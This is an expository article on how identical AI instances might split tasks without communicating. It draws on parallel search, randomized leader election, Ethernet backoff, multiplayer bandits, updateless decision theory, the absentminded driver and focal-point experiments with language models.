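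Collet and Korman mainly studied players who each seek their own reward, which is also relevant when instances are rewarded individually. If two instances that pick the same bug split its value, both always take A in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching alone, and nobody fixes B. If colliding instances get nothing, each takes A two times in three in equilibrium, which is also the best policy for the group. A harsher rule, under which each instance in a collision loses half the bug's value, does slightly worse. Each instance then takes A only 56% of the time, and the bugs they fix are worth 1.148 in total on average. Collet and Korman proved that paying nothing for a collision is the only rule of its kind that leads to the best coverage whatever the bugs are worth.

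### Searching without coordination

Sometimes the aim is for any one instance to find something quickly, rather than for the group to cover many tasks. For example, several instances might look for one fault that could be in any of a thousand files. Each instance opens many files, but if it learns nothing about the others' progress, it could choose a random order for all the files before it starts. Its search is then still a single independent random choice, in which each option is a complete order of the files.

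Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in any of the files. According to *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017), the best policy is for each searcher to repeatedly open a random file that it has not opened before. After each of *k* searchers has opened a fraction *s* of the files, the probability that none has found the fault is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. Integrating this from *s* = 0 to 1 shows that each searcher opens 1/(*k* + 1) of the files on average. With perfect division the average is 1/(2*k*), so searching without coordination takes 2*k*/(*k* + 1) times as long, which is always less than twice as long. Ten instances would each open about 91 of the thousand files, compared with 50 under perfect division. If all ten went through the files in the same order, each would open about 500, the same as one instance working alone.

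The problem is harder when the list has an order of importance and no known end. In *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015) imagine an infinite row of boxes in which an adversary hides a treasure in box *x*. All *k* searchers run the same program with private randomness, each opens one box per step, and they cannot communicate until one finds the treasure. A single searcher does best by opening the boxes in order, which takes *x* steps. The *speed-up* of a group is *x* divided by the group's expected time, in the worst case over very distant boxes. If the searchers could divide the boxes perfectly, searcher 1 would open boxes 1, *k* + 1, 2*k* + 1 and so on, searcher 2 would do the same starting from box 2, and the speed-up would be *k*.

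In their algorithm, each searcher opens boxes at random from a growing pool. It opens two of the first *k* + 1 boxes, then two more from the first 2(*k* + 1), then two more from the first 3(*k* + 1), and never opens the same box twice. A larger pool would reduce overlap between the searchers but delay opening the boxes near the front, where finding the treasure is more urgent.

A rough calculation gives the speed-up. At step *t* the pool contains about (*k* + 1)*t*/2 boxes, so box *x* enters it at about step *t*₀ = 2*x*/(*k* + 1). A searcher has already opened *t* boxes, which leaves (*k* − 1)*t*/2 to choose from, so its chance of opening box *x* in the next step is about 2/((*k* − 1)*t*). Its chance of still not having opened the box by step *t* then shrinks as (*t*₀/*t*) to the power 2/(*k* − 1). For all *k* searchers to have missed it, the exponent becomes 2*k*/(*k* − 1). Adding up the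 expected wait gives

$$t_0\left(1+\frac{k-1}{k+1}\right)=\frac{4k}{(k+1)^2}\,x$$

The speed-up with *k* searchers is therefore (*k* + 1)²/(4*k*). Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that no algorithm without coordination can beat this for any *k*. With two searchers the speed-up is only 9/8, so a treasure in box 900 takes about 800 steps to find, compared with 450 under perfect division. For large groups it approaches *k*/4.

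The adversary accounts for part of this cost. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (2016) gives better speed-ups for a treasure whose position is random. Korman and Rodeh also show that if the searchers know only which boxes are more likely than others, a group of any size needs at most about four times as long as with perfect division, plus ten steps. The best speed-ups for each setting are:

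| | Two searchers | Three searchers | Many searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perfect division** | 2 | 3 | *k* |
| **Finite list, every box equally likely** | 3/2 | 2 | about *k*/2 |
| **Ordered list, random position** | 6/5 | 3/2 | about *k*/3 |
| **Ordered list, adversary picks the position** | 9/8 | 4/3 | about *k*/4 |

Perfect division can also fail if one searcher crashes, because the others never open the rest of its boxes, and the treasure may be in one of them. Independent searchers have no assigned shares, so if some crash, the rest can still find the treasure. A group that expects up to *f* crashes can run the algorithm designed for *k* − *f* searchers and get at least the speed-up of a group of that size.

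Differences between the searchers' lists cause similar problems. In an example from Fraigniaud and colleagues, one searcher opens the boxes at odd positions and the other opens those at even positions, but one of them has mistakenly added an extra box to its list. After the extra box, both searchers open the same boxes and skip the same ones. The random algorithm keeps its full speed-up as long as the ratio of a box's position on each searcher's list to its true position approaches 1 further down the list.

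## How do random retries break a tie?

With a single random draw each, two instances pick the same bug half the time. If they find out that they collided and may choose again, the tie rarely lasts long. Suppose each flips a fair coin in every round until their choices differ. Each round has a 1/2 chance of separating them, whatever happened before, so the chance that the tie survives *k* rounds is 2⁻ᵏ. After ten rounds that is about one in a thousand. The expected number of rounds *E* satisfies

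$$E = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$

because they always play one round, and half the time they are then back where they started. So *E* is 2. An uneven coin slows them down, but not by much unless it is very uneven. If both take A with probability *p*, they need 1/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) rounds on average, which is 2.1 for a 60–40 lean and 5.6 for 90–10.

Both instances learn the same thing from a collision, so only their next private random draws can separate them. A shared lock would separate them by letting only one proceed.

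FireWire, a standard for connecting digital devices, uses coin flips to break ties. According to Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, the devices elect a leader by sending requests inwards through a tree, and the last two may send each other a request at the same time. Each then decides at random whether to ask again immediately or wait for the other. A fair coin breaks the tie in the fewest rounds, but not necessarily in the least time, because a round in which both wait takes longer.

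### Random labels on a ring

Randomness can also break ties in larger groups, because Angluin's theorem covers only deterministic processes. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, by Itai and Rodeh, presents several election algorithms for anonymous rings in which each process has its own random number generator. All of these algorithms use messages, so they suit instances that can communicate but have no identifiers. *Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings* (Fokkink and Pang, 2006) describes the version with random labels, in which messages travel one way round the ring and every process knows the ring's size, *n*.

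1. Each process draws a random label from 1 to *k* and sends it to the next process. The message also carries a hop count, which goes up by one at each step, and a mark that starts out clean.
2. A process that receives a higher label than its own drops out. From then on it only passes messages along. A process that receives a lower label discards the message.
3. If a process receives its own label after fewer than *n* hops, another process must have drawn the same one. It makes the mark dirty and passes the message on.
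4. After *n* hops a message is back with its sender. If the mark is clean, the sender becomes leader. If it is dirty, the sender draws a new label and enters another round, along with the others that share the highest label.

Here is one run with four processes, where P sends to Q, Q to R, R to S, and S back to P:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1 label** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **After round 1** | draws again | out | draws again | out |
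| **Round 2 label** | 2 | – | 4 | – |
| **After round 2** | out | out | leader | out |

In round 1, P's 3 knocks out Q, and R's 3 knocks out S. The messages carrying 1 and 2 stop after one hop. P's message then reaches R, which has the same label and marks the message dirty. P does the same to R's message. Both messages return dirty after four hops, so P and R draw again. In round 2, R discards P's 2, while R's 4 knocks out P and returns clean.

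Four processes drawing from four labels need 1.6 rounds on average, and more labels mean fewer ties. *Synchronous Leader Election Protocol*, a case study for PRISM, software that checks probabilistic systems, models a variant that elects the process with the highest label nobody else drew. This rule would have made S the leader in the first round of the run above.

Messages also need a round number if they can overtake one another. Fokkink and Pang give an example on a ring of three where two processes tie for the highest label and the third process's message is slow. The two draw new labels, which both happen to be lower than the one in the slow message. When that message arrives, it eliminates both processes, and the ring has no leader. A round number lets them recognise the message as old.

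Another of Itai and Rodeh's algorithms needs no labels. When *a* processes remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, which maximises the chance of getting exactly one candidate. Each candidate sends a signal once round the ring, and every process counts the signals that pass. A single candidate becomes leader. If there are several, only they go on to the next phase, and if there are none, the phase is repeated. Two processes need two phases on average, as with the coin, and the average rises towards only 2.44 as the ring grows. If all the processes competed again in every phase, it would approach *e*, or 2.72.

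The processes can do better by recording when each signal passes, a suggestion Itai and Rodeh credit to Lempel. These times show how the candidates are spaced around the ring. Unless the spacing looks the same after a partial rotation, it gives every process a different position. For large rings, this method takes 1.58 phases on average.

### Why the ring's size matters

A process in the label algorithm recognises its own message by the hop count, which fails if the process has the wrong ring size. If the processes are set for a ring of three but the ring has six, a message with a high label can pass two processes and reach a third with a clean mark and a hop count of 3. The third process then treats the message as its own and wrongly becomes leader.

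Processes in a ring can eliminate rivals without knowing how many there are. *The Bit Complexity of Randomized Leader Election on a Ring* (Abrahamson, Adler and colleagues, 1986) describes a procedure in which the processes toss coins and pass on the results, and a process drops out if it sends tails and receives heads. Each phase eliminates at least half of the contenders, but never all of them. The last contender can't detect that it is alone, so it keeps sending coin tosses round the ring to itself until a separate check stops it. That check needs either distinct identifiers or some knowledge of the ring's size.

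Knowing the ring's size to within a factor of two is enough. Itai and Rodeh assume that the size is between *N* and 2*N* − 1, and have each candidate send a signal that travels *N* − 1 steps. A lone candidate never receives its own signal, because the ring is longer than *N* − 1 steps. If there are two or more candidates, some pair must be at most *N* − 1 steps apart, so at least one candidate receives another's signal and can warn the rest. With *N* = 4, the signals travel three steps. On a ring of seven, one of any two candidates is at most three steps ahead of the other, so the signal reaches it. On a ring of eight, two candidates can be four steps apart in both directions, so neither receives a signal and each wrongly concludes that it is alone.

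Itai and Rodeh prove that no better check avoids this. If the processes always stop and are never wrong about the size on a ring of *N*, they must sometimes be wrong on a ring of 2*N*, since opposite processes might make the same random draws, and the covering argument then applies. If message delays are unpredictable and nothing is known about the size, the processes can't guarantee any fixed probability of being right on every ring, because a long enough ring will almost certainly contain a stretch that repeats the draws that made the processes on a short ring stop. The same limits apply to electing a leader, because a leader could then count the processes.

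When the processes know how many of them there are, Itai and Rodeh's algorithms never elect the wrong number of leaders. However, no fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to be enough, because all the processes might draw the same labels every time and stay as alike as deterministic ones. The probability of running forever is zero, but any deadline leaves some chance of failure. When the processes don't know their number, *n*, Itai and Rodeh offer a method in which each process keeps raising its estimate of *n* and tests each value *r* times. Messages eventually stop, though no process can detect that the work is over, and the estimate is wrong with probability at most 2 to the power −*nr*/2.

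The prompt can easily include the number of AI instances. Knowing this number doesn't break the symmetry, but it lets each instance tell when it has heard from all the others.

### Waiting a random time

Instances that can't exchange labels can still break a tie if they can detect a collision. On the early Ethernet, computers shared one cable, and two packets sent at the same time garbled each other. *Ethernet* (Metcalfe and Boggs, 1976) describes how a computer that detects a collision stops sending, waits for a random time and tries again. Although the packets are messages, the computers use nothing in them to decide who goes first. They succeed by choosing different times to send.

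The waits grow with each collision, a method known as *exponential backoff*. IEEE's *CSMA/CD backoff* (1997), a ruling from the engineering body that maintains the standard, quotes the exact rule. Time comes in slots long enough to detect a collision. Before its *n*th retry, a station waits *r* slots, where *r* is a random whole number with

$$0 \le r < 2^k, \qquad k = \min(n, 10)$$

Two stations therefore choose between two waiting times on the first retry, four on the second and eight on the third, and the number keeps doubling. If a difference of one slot is enough to separate them, they collide again with probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The chance that a tie survives four retries is 1 in 1,024. If they flipped a coin each time, they would need ten retries to reach the same chance. On average, the stations need 1.64 retries to break the tie. Later waits can be long, so the range starts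 small.

Longer waits matter more when many stations compete. If *Q* stations are waiting, the best sending probability in each slot is again 1/*Q*. Metcalfe and Boggs calculate that an average of (1 − *A*)/*A* slots are lost before a station gets through, where *A* is the chance that exactly one station sends in a slot. That is 1 slot for two stations, 1.6 for ten and never more than about 1.7. The value of *Q* isn't available to the stations, so each roughly estimates how busy the cable is from its own collisions. A station stops trying and reports an error after a set number of failures, so Ethernet meets its deadline by accepting that some transmissions fail.

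Backoff is weak when new competitors keep arriving. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026), in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*, prove a conjecture that David Aldous made in 1987. In their model, a random number of new messages joins at every step, and a message that has collided *k* times sends with probability *p*ₖ. The expected time until the backlog clears again is infinite, whatever the values of *p*ₖ and however few messages arrive on average. If the sending probability never falls, only finitely many messages ever get through. The theorem doesn't describe real Ethernet networks exactly, because they add queues and drop packets, and it doesn't apply to a fixed group of instances settling one tie. But it is a reason not to rely on backoff alone when a developer keeps launching new instances that compete for the same resource.

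### Musical chairs

Backoff lets instances take turns using one resource. When there are several options, an instance that finds a free one can keep it. Researchers have studied this as a multiplayer *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. In each round, every player picks one of *K* options with unknown average payoffs, and players who pick the same option get nothing. Radio devices looking for a clear channel face this problem.

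*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) presents a solution called Musical Chairs. The players first choose at random for long enough to learn which options give the best rewards and to work out from their collisions how many players there are. With ten options and four players, a player avoids the other three with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, so one that collides in about 27% of rounds can infer that there are three others. Once the players know their number, *N*, each picks at random among the best *N* options until it has one to itself, then stays there permanently. It must stay even if players who are still searching collide with it.

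With two players and two options, this is the coin flip again and takes two rounds on average. With three of each, the chances in one round are:

| Players still searching | None settles | One settles | Two settle | Three settle | Expected rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | – | 3 |
| **2** | 3/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | – | 3.5 |
| **3** | 1/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 2/9 | 3.75 |

The last column is calculated from the top row down. A lone searcher finds the free option one time in three, so it needs three rounds on average. For two searchers, *E* = 1 + (4/9) × 3 + (3/9)*E*, which gives 3.5, and the same method gives 3.75 for three. If all three drew again after every collision, they would need 4.5 rounds on average.

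Staying put makes far more difference in larger groups. Ten instances that all redraw among ten tasks until their choices differ need about 2,800 rounds on average. Rosenski and colleagues prove that under Musical Chairs a player settles within *e*²*N* rounds on average, or 74 for ten players. The true average is lower, at most *N* rounds. When *u* players are searching for *u* free options, each settles in a given round with probability (*u*/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*)ᵘ⁻¹, which is smallest when *u* is 1, where it equals 1/*N*. After 66 rounds, the probability that any of the ten is still searching is under 1%.

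Settled players also have something like an identifier, since each holds a different option. According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), some later algorithms start with musical chairs so that players can then rotate through the options without colliding while they learn the payoffs.

In *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018), players aren't told when they collide, so a player who gets no reward can't tell whether it collided or was unlucky. Musical chairs still works, and the chance that a player remains unsettled still falls exponentially with the number of attempts, though more slowly than when collisions are announced. *An Instance-Dependent Analysis for the Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (2021) uses the very low reward from a collision as a signal, so players can communicate through the options they share.

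### Bandit players who never collide

All these methods rely on some collisions. However, Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, found a strategy for players who never communicate that avoids collisions entirely with probability at least 1 − 1/*T* over *T* rounds. The players' total shortfall from the best possible payoff grows only about as fast as √*T*. Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, had earlier done this for two players and three options.

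Each player sees different random rewards, so their estimates of the payoffs differ slightly. Suppose Alice takes option 1 and Bob takes option 2 when those two look best. If 1 and 3 look best, Alice should keep 1 and Bob should take 3, so that they don't collide if only one of them has switched. For the same reason, if 2 and 3 look best, Bob should keep 2 and Alice should take 3. But when 1 and 2 are nearly equal and 3 is clearly better, Alice may think that 2 and 3 are best while Bob thinks that 1 and 3 are, and then both take 3. A buffer zone between those two cases, in which Alice takes 1 and Bob takes 2, prevents this. It leaves option 3 unused, but neither player's choice in the zone can collide with the other's choice just across the border. A public random draw sets the borders, so the true payoffs are unlikely to fall near one.

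This strategy assumes that the players agree on it in advance, see the same public random draws and keep count of the same rounds. The players are also numbered: at time *t* in the opening phase, player *X* takes option *X* + *t*, returning to the first option after the last. Alice and Bob know from the start which of them is which, but identical instances don't. If those instances all ran Alice's part, they would collide in the first round. So Bubeck and colleagues show how numbered players can stay apart as they learn, which is a different problem from breaking a tie between identical ones.

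### Reacting by a fixed rule

Retries don't help if both instances react to a collision by the same deterministic rule. If both have chosen bug A and their rule is "after a collision, switch to the other bug", they both move to B, collide there, and both move back to A. Language models can fall into this loop too. If the rule is to wait five minutes before trying again, they collide again five minutes later.

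Such a rule can still fail when the first choice is random. Suppose three instances each pick a task from a list at random, and two pick task 1 while the third picks task 2. If the rule is to move one place down the list after a collision, the first two both move to task 2 and collide with the third. From then on, all three move down the list together.

Metcalfe and Boggs saw a mild form of this on their network. Stations waiting for a packet to pass all started sending as soon as it ended, collided, and separated only because each then chose a random delay before resending. Someone later asked IEEE whether a device could keep *k* at 0 and always resend immediately, and IEEE said no, citing fairness and network performance. One such device would send before its neighbours, and two would collide on every attempt.

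Random delays fail in the same way if they aren't independent. The Ethernet standard therefore calls for random numbers that are as uncorrelated as possible between stations. Two language-model instances that share a random seed would choose the same delay after every collision.

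## What should an agent do if its copies reason as it does?

Coin flips and random delays break ties when a designer has told every instance to use them. Suppose instead that an instance in the two-bug game gets one choice and no advice on how to make it. It knows that a copy with the same policy is reading the same prompt, and it wants both bugs fixed. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, and its answer here depends on what the instance assumes about its copy's choice while comparing its own options.

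### Predicting the copy

Identical instances fail to divide work if each predicts the other's move and chooses the best reply, which is the usual approach in game theory. If each predicts that the other will take task A, both take task B. If they think one step further, each predicts that the other will take B, so both take A.

Using probabilities doesn't fix this approach. Let *q* be the probability that the copy takes A. Taking A succeeds with probability 1 − *q*, and taking B succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is above 1/2, the best reply is to take B every time, but the copy does the same, so the prediction was wrong. If *q* is below 1/2, both take A and the prediction is wrong again. The only consistent prediction is *q* = 1/2, and then A, B and a coin flip all succeed half the time, so the instance has no reason to prefer the coin. If it breaks the tie by taking the bug at the top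 of the list, its copy does too, and the prediction of 1/2 was also wrong.

The problem arises because each instance treats its copy's choice as fixed when comparing its own options. *Causal decision theory* recommends this because it ranks options by what they would cause, and neither instance's choice causes the other's.

### Treating a choice as evidence

*Evidential decision theory* ranks each option by the outcome the agent should expect, given that it chooses that option. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who reason evidentially can cooperate if they think their decisions are correlated closely enough.

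In the two-bug game, an instance that always takes A, or always takes B, should expect its copy to do the same, and the pair scores 0. If it flips a coin, it should expect its copy to flip one too, and two separate coins differ half the time. A fair coin is the best option because the chance that the two instances differ, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is highest when *p* = 1/2. Hofstadter's answer to the Platonia dilemma, to volunteer with probability 1/*n*, follows from the same reasoning. In a convergence task, this reasoning favours a fixed choice, because an instance that takes A can expect its copy to take A too.

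The argument holds even if the copies don't match perfectly. Suppose an instance assigns probability *c* to its copy matching any fixed choice it makes. A fixed choice then succeeds with probability 1 − *c*. A fair coin succeeds half the time whatever the copy does, because one of its two faces always selects the bug the copy leaves. The coin is better when *c* is above 1/2, and a fixed choice is better when *c* is below 1/2, for example if the instance has good reason to think that its copy sees the list in reverse order.

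When instances sample their output, an instance's own choice is evidence about the policy it shares with its copy, not about the copy's random draw. If it already knew that the policy takes A 60% of the time, it would learn nothing more about its copy from taking A itself. But an instance that doesn't know its own probabilities can learn about them from where its reasoning is heading. If the argument for A seems overwhelming, it probably seems overwhelming to the copy too, so both may choose A and collide.

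### Choosing a rule for every input

If the copies' inputs differ, they can do better than flipping a coin. Wei Dai (2010), in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, imagined two copies numbered 1 and 2. Each learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options, and nothing otherwise. A rule such as "1 takes A and 2 takes B" always wins, but the opposite rule works equally well. The difficulty is how an agent that already knows its number could arrive at one rule rather than the other by its own reasoning.

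The example exposed a flaw in Dai's own theory, *updateless decision theory* or UDT. A UDT agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it received any information. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the first version, UDT1, formally. When the algorithm receives an input *X*, it computes the expected value of every possible output *Y*:

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

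Each *E* is a way the world might go, and *U*(*E*) is its value. *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the world goes that way if the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X*. The algorithm returns the output with the highest expected value. McAllister calls *M* the algorithm's mathematical intuition, and the formal description does not specify how *M* works.

In Dai's game, the two copies get $20 in total if one takes A and the other takes B, and nothing if they take the same option. Suppose *M* gives the same probability *r* that the two outputs differ, whichever option copy 1 takes. Then A and B are each worth 20*r* dollars in expectation, and copy 2 finds the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies take A and get nothing. This seemed to be a counterexample to Dai's assumption that, because UDT1 takes into account how its copies' choices are linked, choosing the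 best output for each input would add up to the best overall plan.

Choosing each output separately can also fail when there is no tie. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees the result of a coin flip and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, asks for the same amount. Suppose a UDT1 agent expects the simulation to ask for $10 with probability above 2/3, whatever it does itself. Asking for $10 then has the higher expected value. If the simulation reasons the same way, it too asks for $10, and the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20.

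*UDT1.01* describes this as a game between versions of one agent in different situations. They all want the same outcome, but they can still be stuck in an arrangement that none can improve by changing only its own move. This is a problem for UDT1, which considers only one version's move at a time.

Dai's revised theory, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. It goes through every mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, computes what would happen if all copies used that mapping, and picks the best one. Only then does each copy look up the output for its own input. In McAllister's notation, the value of a mapping is

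$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Dai's game has four mappings:

| Output for copy 1 | Output for copy 2 | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for the best, so the copies also need to break the tie in the same way. If copy 1 uses the mapping in which 1 takes A, and copy 2 uses the one in which 2 takes A, both take A. A fixed rule, such as using whichever winning mapping comes first alphabetically, prevents this. Identical copies with such a rule will choose the same mapping, because neither has used its number yet. UDT1.1 has in effect replaced a divergence task with a convergence task, which identical copies are good at. If each copy picked one of the two winning mappings at random, they would succeed only half the time, no better than if each had chosen its task by flipping a coin.

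When two instances receive the same input, UDT1.1's mapping from inputs to actions has only one entry, which both use. Even if that entry can assign probabilities to actions, UDT1.1 can do no better than having each instance flip a fair coin.

In later forum comments, one participant replied that UDT1 already allows agents that win Dai's game. Since the theory doesn't specify *M*, a programmer can make copy 1 certain that copy 2 will take B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will take A. Copy 1 then takes A, copy 2 takes B, and both are right about each other. Another participant called this cheating, because a suitable *M* can make an agent do anything, including the worst thing possible.

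The first participant then proposed general conditions for a reasonable *M*. *M* must predict with certainty what follows from each output, the agent must get what it expects, and *M* must correctly predict what would happen if a single output changed. In Dai's game, every *M* that meets these conditions wins. But the conditions allow both winning arrangements, so the programmer still has to choose between them.

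Dai held that something in the algorithm must treat the two arrangements differently, and that nothing in UDT1 does. Dai also doubted that the new conditions answered the charge of cheating, and asked whether they could handle a harder game in which the two agents prefer different arrangements. The reply does prove that some UDT1 agents succeed, but the programmer who picks *M* has done the coordinating for them. UDT1.1 agents, by contrast, find a winning rule themselves once they have a way to break ties.

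The search can take a lot of computation, though. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that receives an observation at each of several steps, so a plan must cover every possible history. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 points at which the agent might have to act, and 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits. Real instances would have to compare a few simple rules instead. *UDT1.01* gives the example of AI copies on an underwater building site, where radio works badly. Each could work out the best plan for all of them and follow its own part, which would save many trips to a meeting point.

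### One driver at two intersections

A single agent can face a similar problem if it forgets what it has done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absentminded driver heading home on a road with two exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. The exits look alike, and at each one the driver can't remember whether there was an earlier one. Economists call this kind of forgetting *imperfect recall*.

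Ideally the driver would continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but no fixed rule does this. "Always exit" earns 0, and "always continue" earns 1. If the driver continues with probability *q*, drawing afresh at each intersection, the expected payoff is

$$4q(1-q) + q^2 = 4q - 3q^2$$

The payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *q* is 2/3. Randomizing therefore beats the best fixed choice, even though the driver has no opponent to outwit.

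Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox in how the driver would reason on the road. Suppose the plan is always to continue. On reaching an intersection, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2, twice as much as the plan. But a driver who would exit here would also have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first, and continuing is better. *Paradox of the absentminded driver* quotes them calling this reasoning "circular". The driver goes back and forth, like the two instances that each try to avoid the bug their copy will choose.

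The calculation on the road changes when the driver follows the random plan, continuing with probability 2/3. The driver then reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of the intersections reached are first ones. Exiting now is worth 4 × 2/5 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 at the second intersection. At the first it is worth 2, because at the next intersection the driver will exit for 4 with probability 1/3 and continue for 1 with probability 2/3. The average is 2 × 3/5 + 1 × 2/5, which is also 1.6, so the driver gains nothing by departing from the plan at this intersection alone.

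The driver can still go wrong by changing the plan for both intersections while keeping the 3/5 probability, which depends on the old plan. The best probability of continuing then appears to be 1/3, but a driver who adopted it would earn only 1 on average. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the considerations differ between planning and acting, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that the danger of abandoning the plan is only apparent. Piccione and Rubinstein replied to critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that they had meant to point out problems with the standard model of imperfect recall.

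The driver at two indistinguishable moments resembles two copies at one moment. The same rule must serve both decisions, but the best outcome requires the decisions to differ, and only separate random draws can make them differ. A driver who tossed a coin once before setting out and followed it at both intersections could get a payoff of at most 1. Two instances that share a random seed are in the same position.

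The driver's problem differs from the copies' in four ways. The driver reaches the second intersection only by continuing at the first, so the chance of facing the second decision depends on the driver's policy, while both copies always choose, whatever their policy is. The driver gets the best result only by continuing and then exiting, but the copies do equally well with A–B or B–A. Continuing past both exits still earns the driver 1, which raises the best probability of continuing from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas the copies score 0 if they pick the same bug. Finally, the driver could leave a note on the dashboard after the first intersection, but copies that act at the same moment have no earlier choice to record.

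### Would one copy gain by deviating?

The driver was indifferent between exiting and continuing at the best random plan, and an instance whose copy flips a fair coin is likewise indifferent between its options. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a general result that explains this indifference. It applies to *common-payoff games*, in which all players receive the same payoff, when interchangeable players share a strategy. A shared strategy is *locally optimal* if those players cannot raise the expected payoff by all making the same small change to it. Every such strategy is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

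To prove it, suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. Now let every player who shares the strategy switch to that action with a small probability, say 1%. With two players, exactly one switches about 2% of the time, and both switch only 0.01% of the time. So when anyone switches, it is usually only one player, which is an improvement on average. If the probability is small enough, this gain outweighs any harm from several players switching at once. A small joint change would then improve the shared strategy, so it wasn't locally optimal.

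In the two-bug game, two instances that each pick A 60% of the time succeed 48% of the time. Either one could raise this to 60% by always picking B. As the proof implies, a small shift towards B by both also helps, and if each picks A 59% of the time, they succeed 48.4% of the time. The improvements stop at 50%, where neither instance can gain by changing alone.

A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily the best shared strategy, as Emmons and colleagues show with two self-driving taxis. One group of people wants to go home and another wants to go to work. If each group needs one taxi, the taxis should go to different groups (a divergence task), and tossing fair coins is the best shared strategy. If each group is so large that it needs both taxis, they should go to the same group (a convergence task). Tossing coins is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither taxi can improve on it alone, but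 it is now the worst shared strategy. So an agent that checks only whether it could gain by deviating can't tell the best shared strategy from the worst.

The theorem also implies that once training reaches a locally optimal shared strategy, retraining one agent while the others stay the same can't improve the team's result, so at least two have to change. If the agents' payoffs differ slightly, or if training stops slightly short of the optimum, an agent can gain only a correspondingly small amount by deviating alone.

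Joint changes can help if the players change in different ways. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared strategy can't be improved by any small joint change if and only if it is deterministic. Flipping a fair coin is random, so some small joint changes improve on it. If one instance moves to 60–40 in favour of A and the other to 60–40 in favour of B, they succeed 52% of the time instead of 50%. If both lean the same way, they succeed only 48% of the time. Identical instances can't choose opposite directions on their own, so they can't make this improvement without help. But if a developer changes one instance so that it leans towards A, the other should always take B.

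To find out how common such instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game 20 times for the best shared strategy and kept the best result, because computing the true optimum is too hard. When the payoffs were random, the best strategy involved randomizing, and was therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on their size. In games whose highest payoffs always came from everyone choosing the same action, the best strategy was always deterministic and stable.

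Sometimes a team does better by not trying to divide the work. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, they would get the higher payoff only 39% of the time. The best shared strategy is for all ten to choose *a*, and no small joint change improves on it.

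## Can focal points split the work?

When a team does best if everyone makes the same choice, people can often settle on one without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that they look for an option that stands out, called a *focal point*, and choose it because they expect the others to notice it too. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random guesses would match one time in a hundred, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100, even though any matching number wins the same prize.

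Focal points therefore suit tasks in which the instances must make the same choice. Suppose one of two bugs crashes the program at launch and the other misplaces a button. If both instances must patch the same bug, they will probably both choose the crash. If they must patch different bugs, they will probably still both choose the crash. If each tries to avoid this by leaving the crash to the other, they may both choose the misplaced button instead.

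A salient rule for dividing the options can help players split them even when a salient option can't. Aharon and colleagues tested models on the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players, Blue and Yellow, each have a square on a 9 × 9 board that also holds several disks. Each player separately assigns every disk to Blue or Yellow. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Five disks can be divided in 32 ways, so two players who assigned them at random would agree on all five only one time in 32.

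The obvious rule is to give each disk to the nearer player. In one of the games, two disks worth 3 each are nearer to Blue, and three disks worth 3, 1 and 2 are nearer to Yellow, so each player gets 6. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, paired with choices that university students had made, played much like a program that always follows this rule. The students' side averaged 32.0 points with this model and 18.8 with the smaller GPT-oss-20B.

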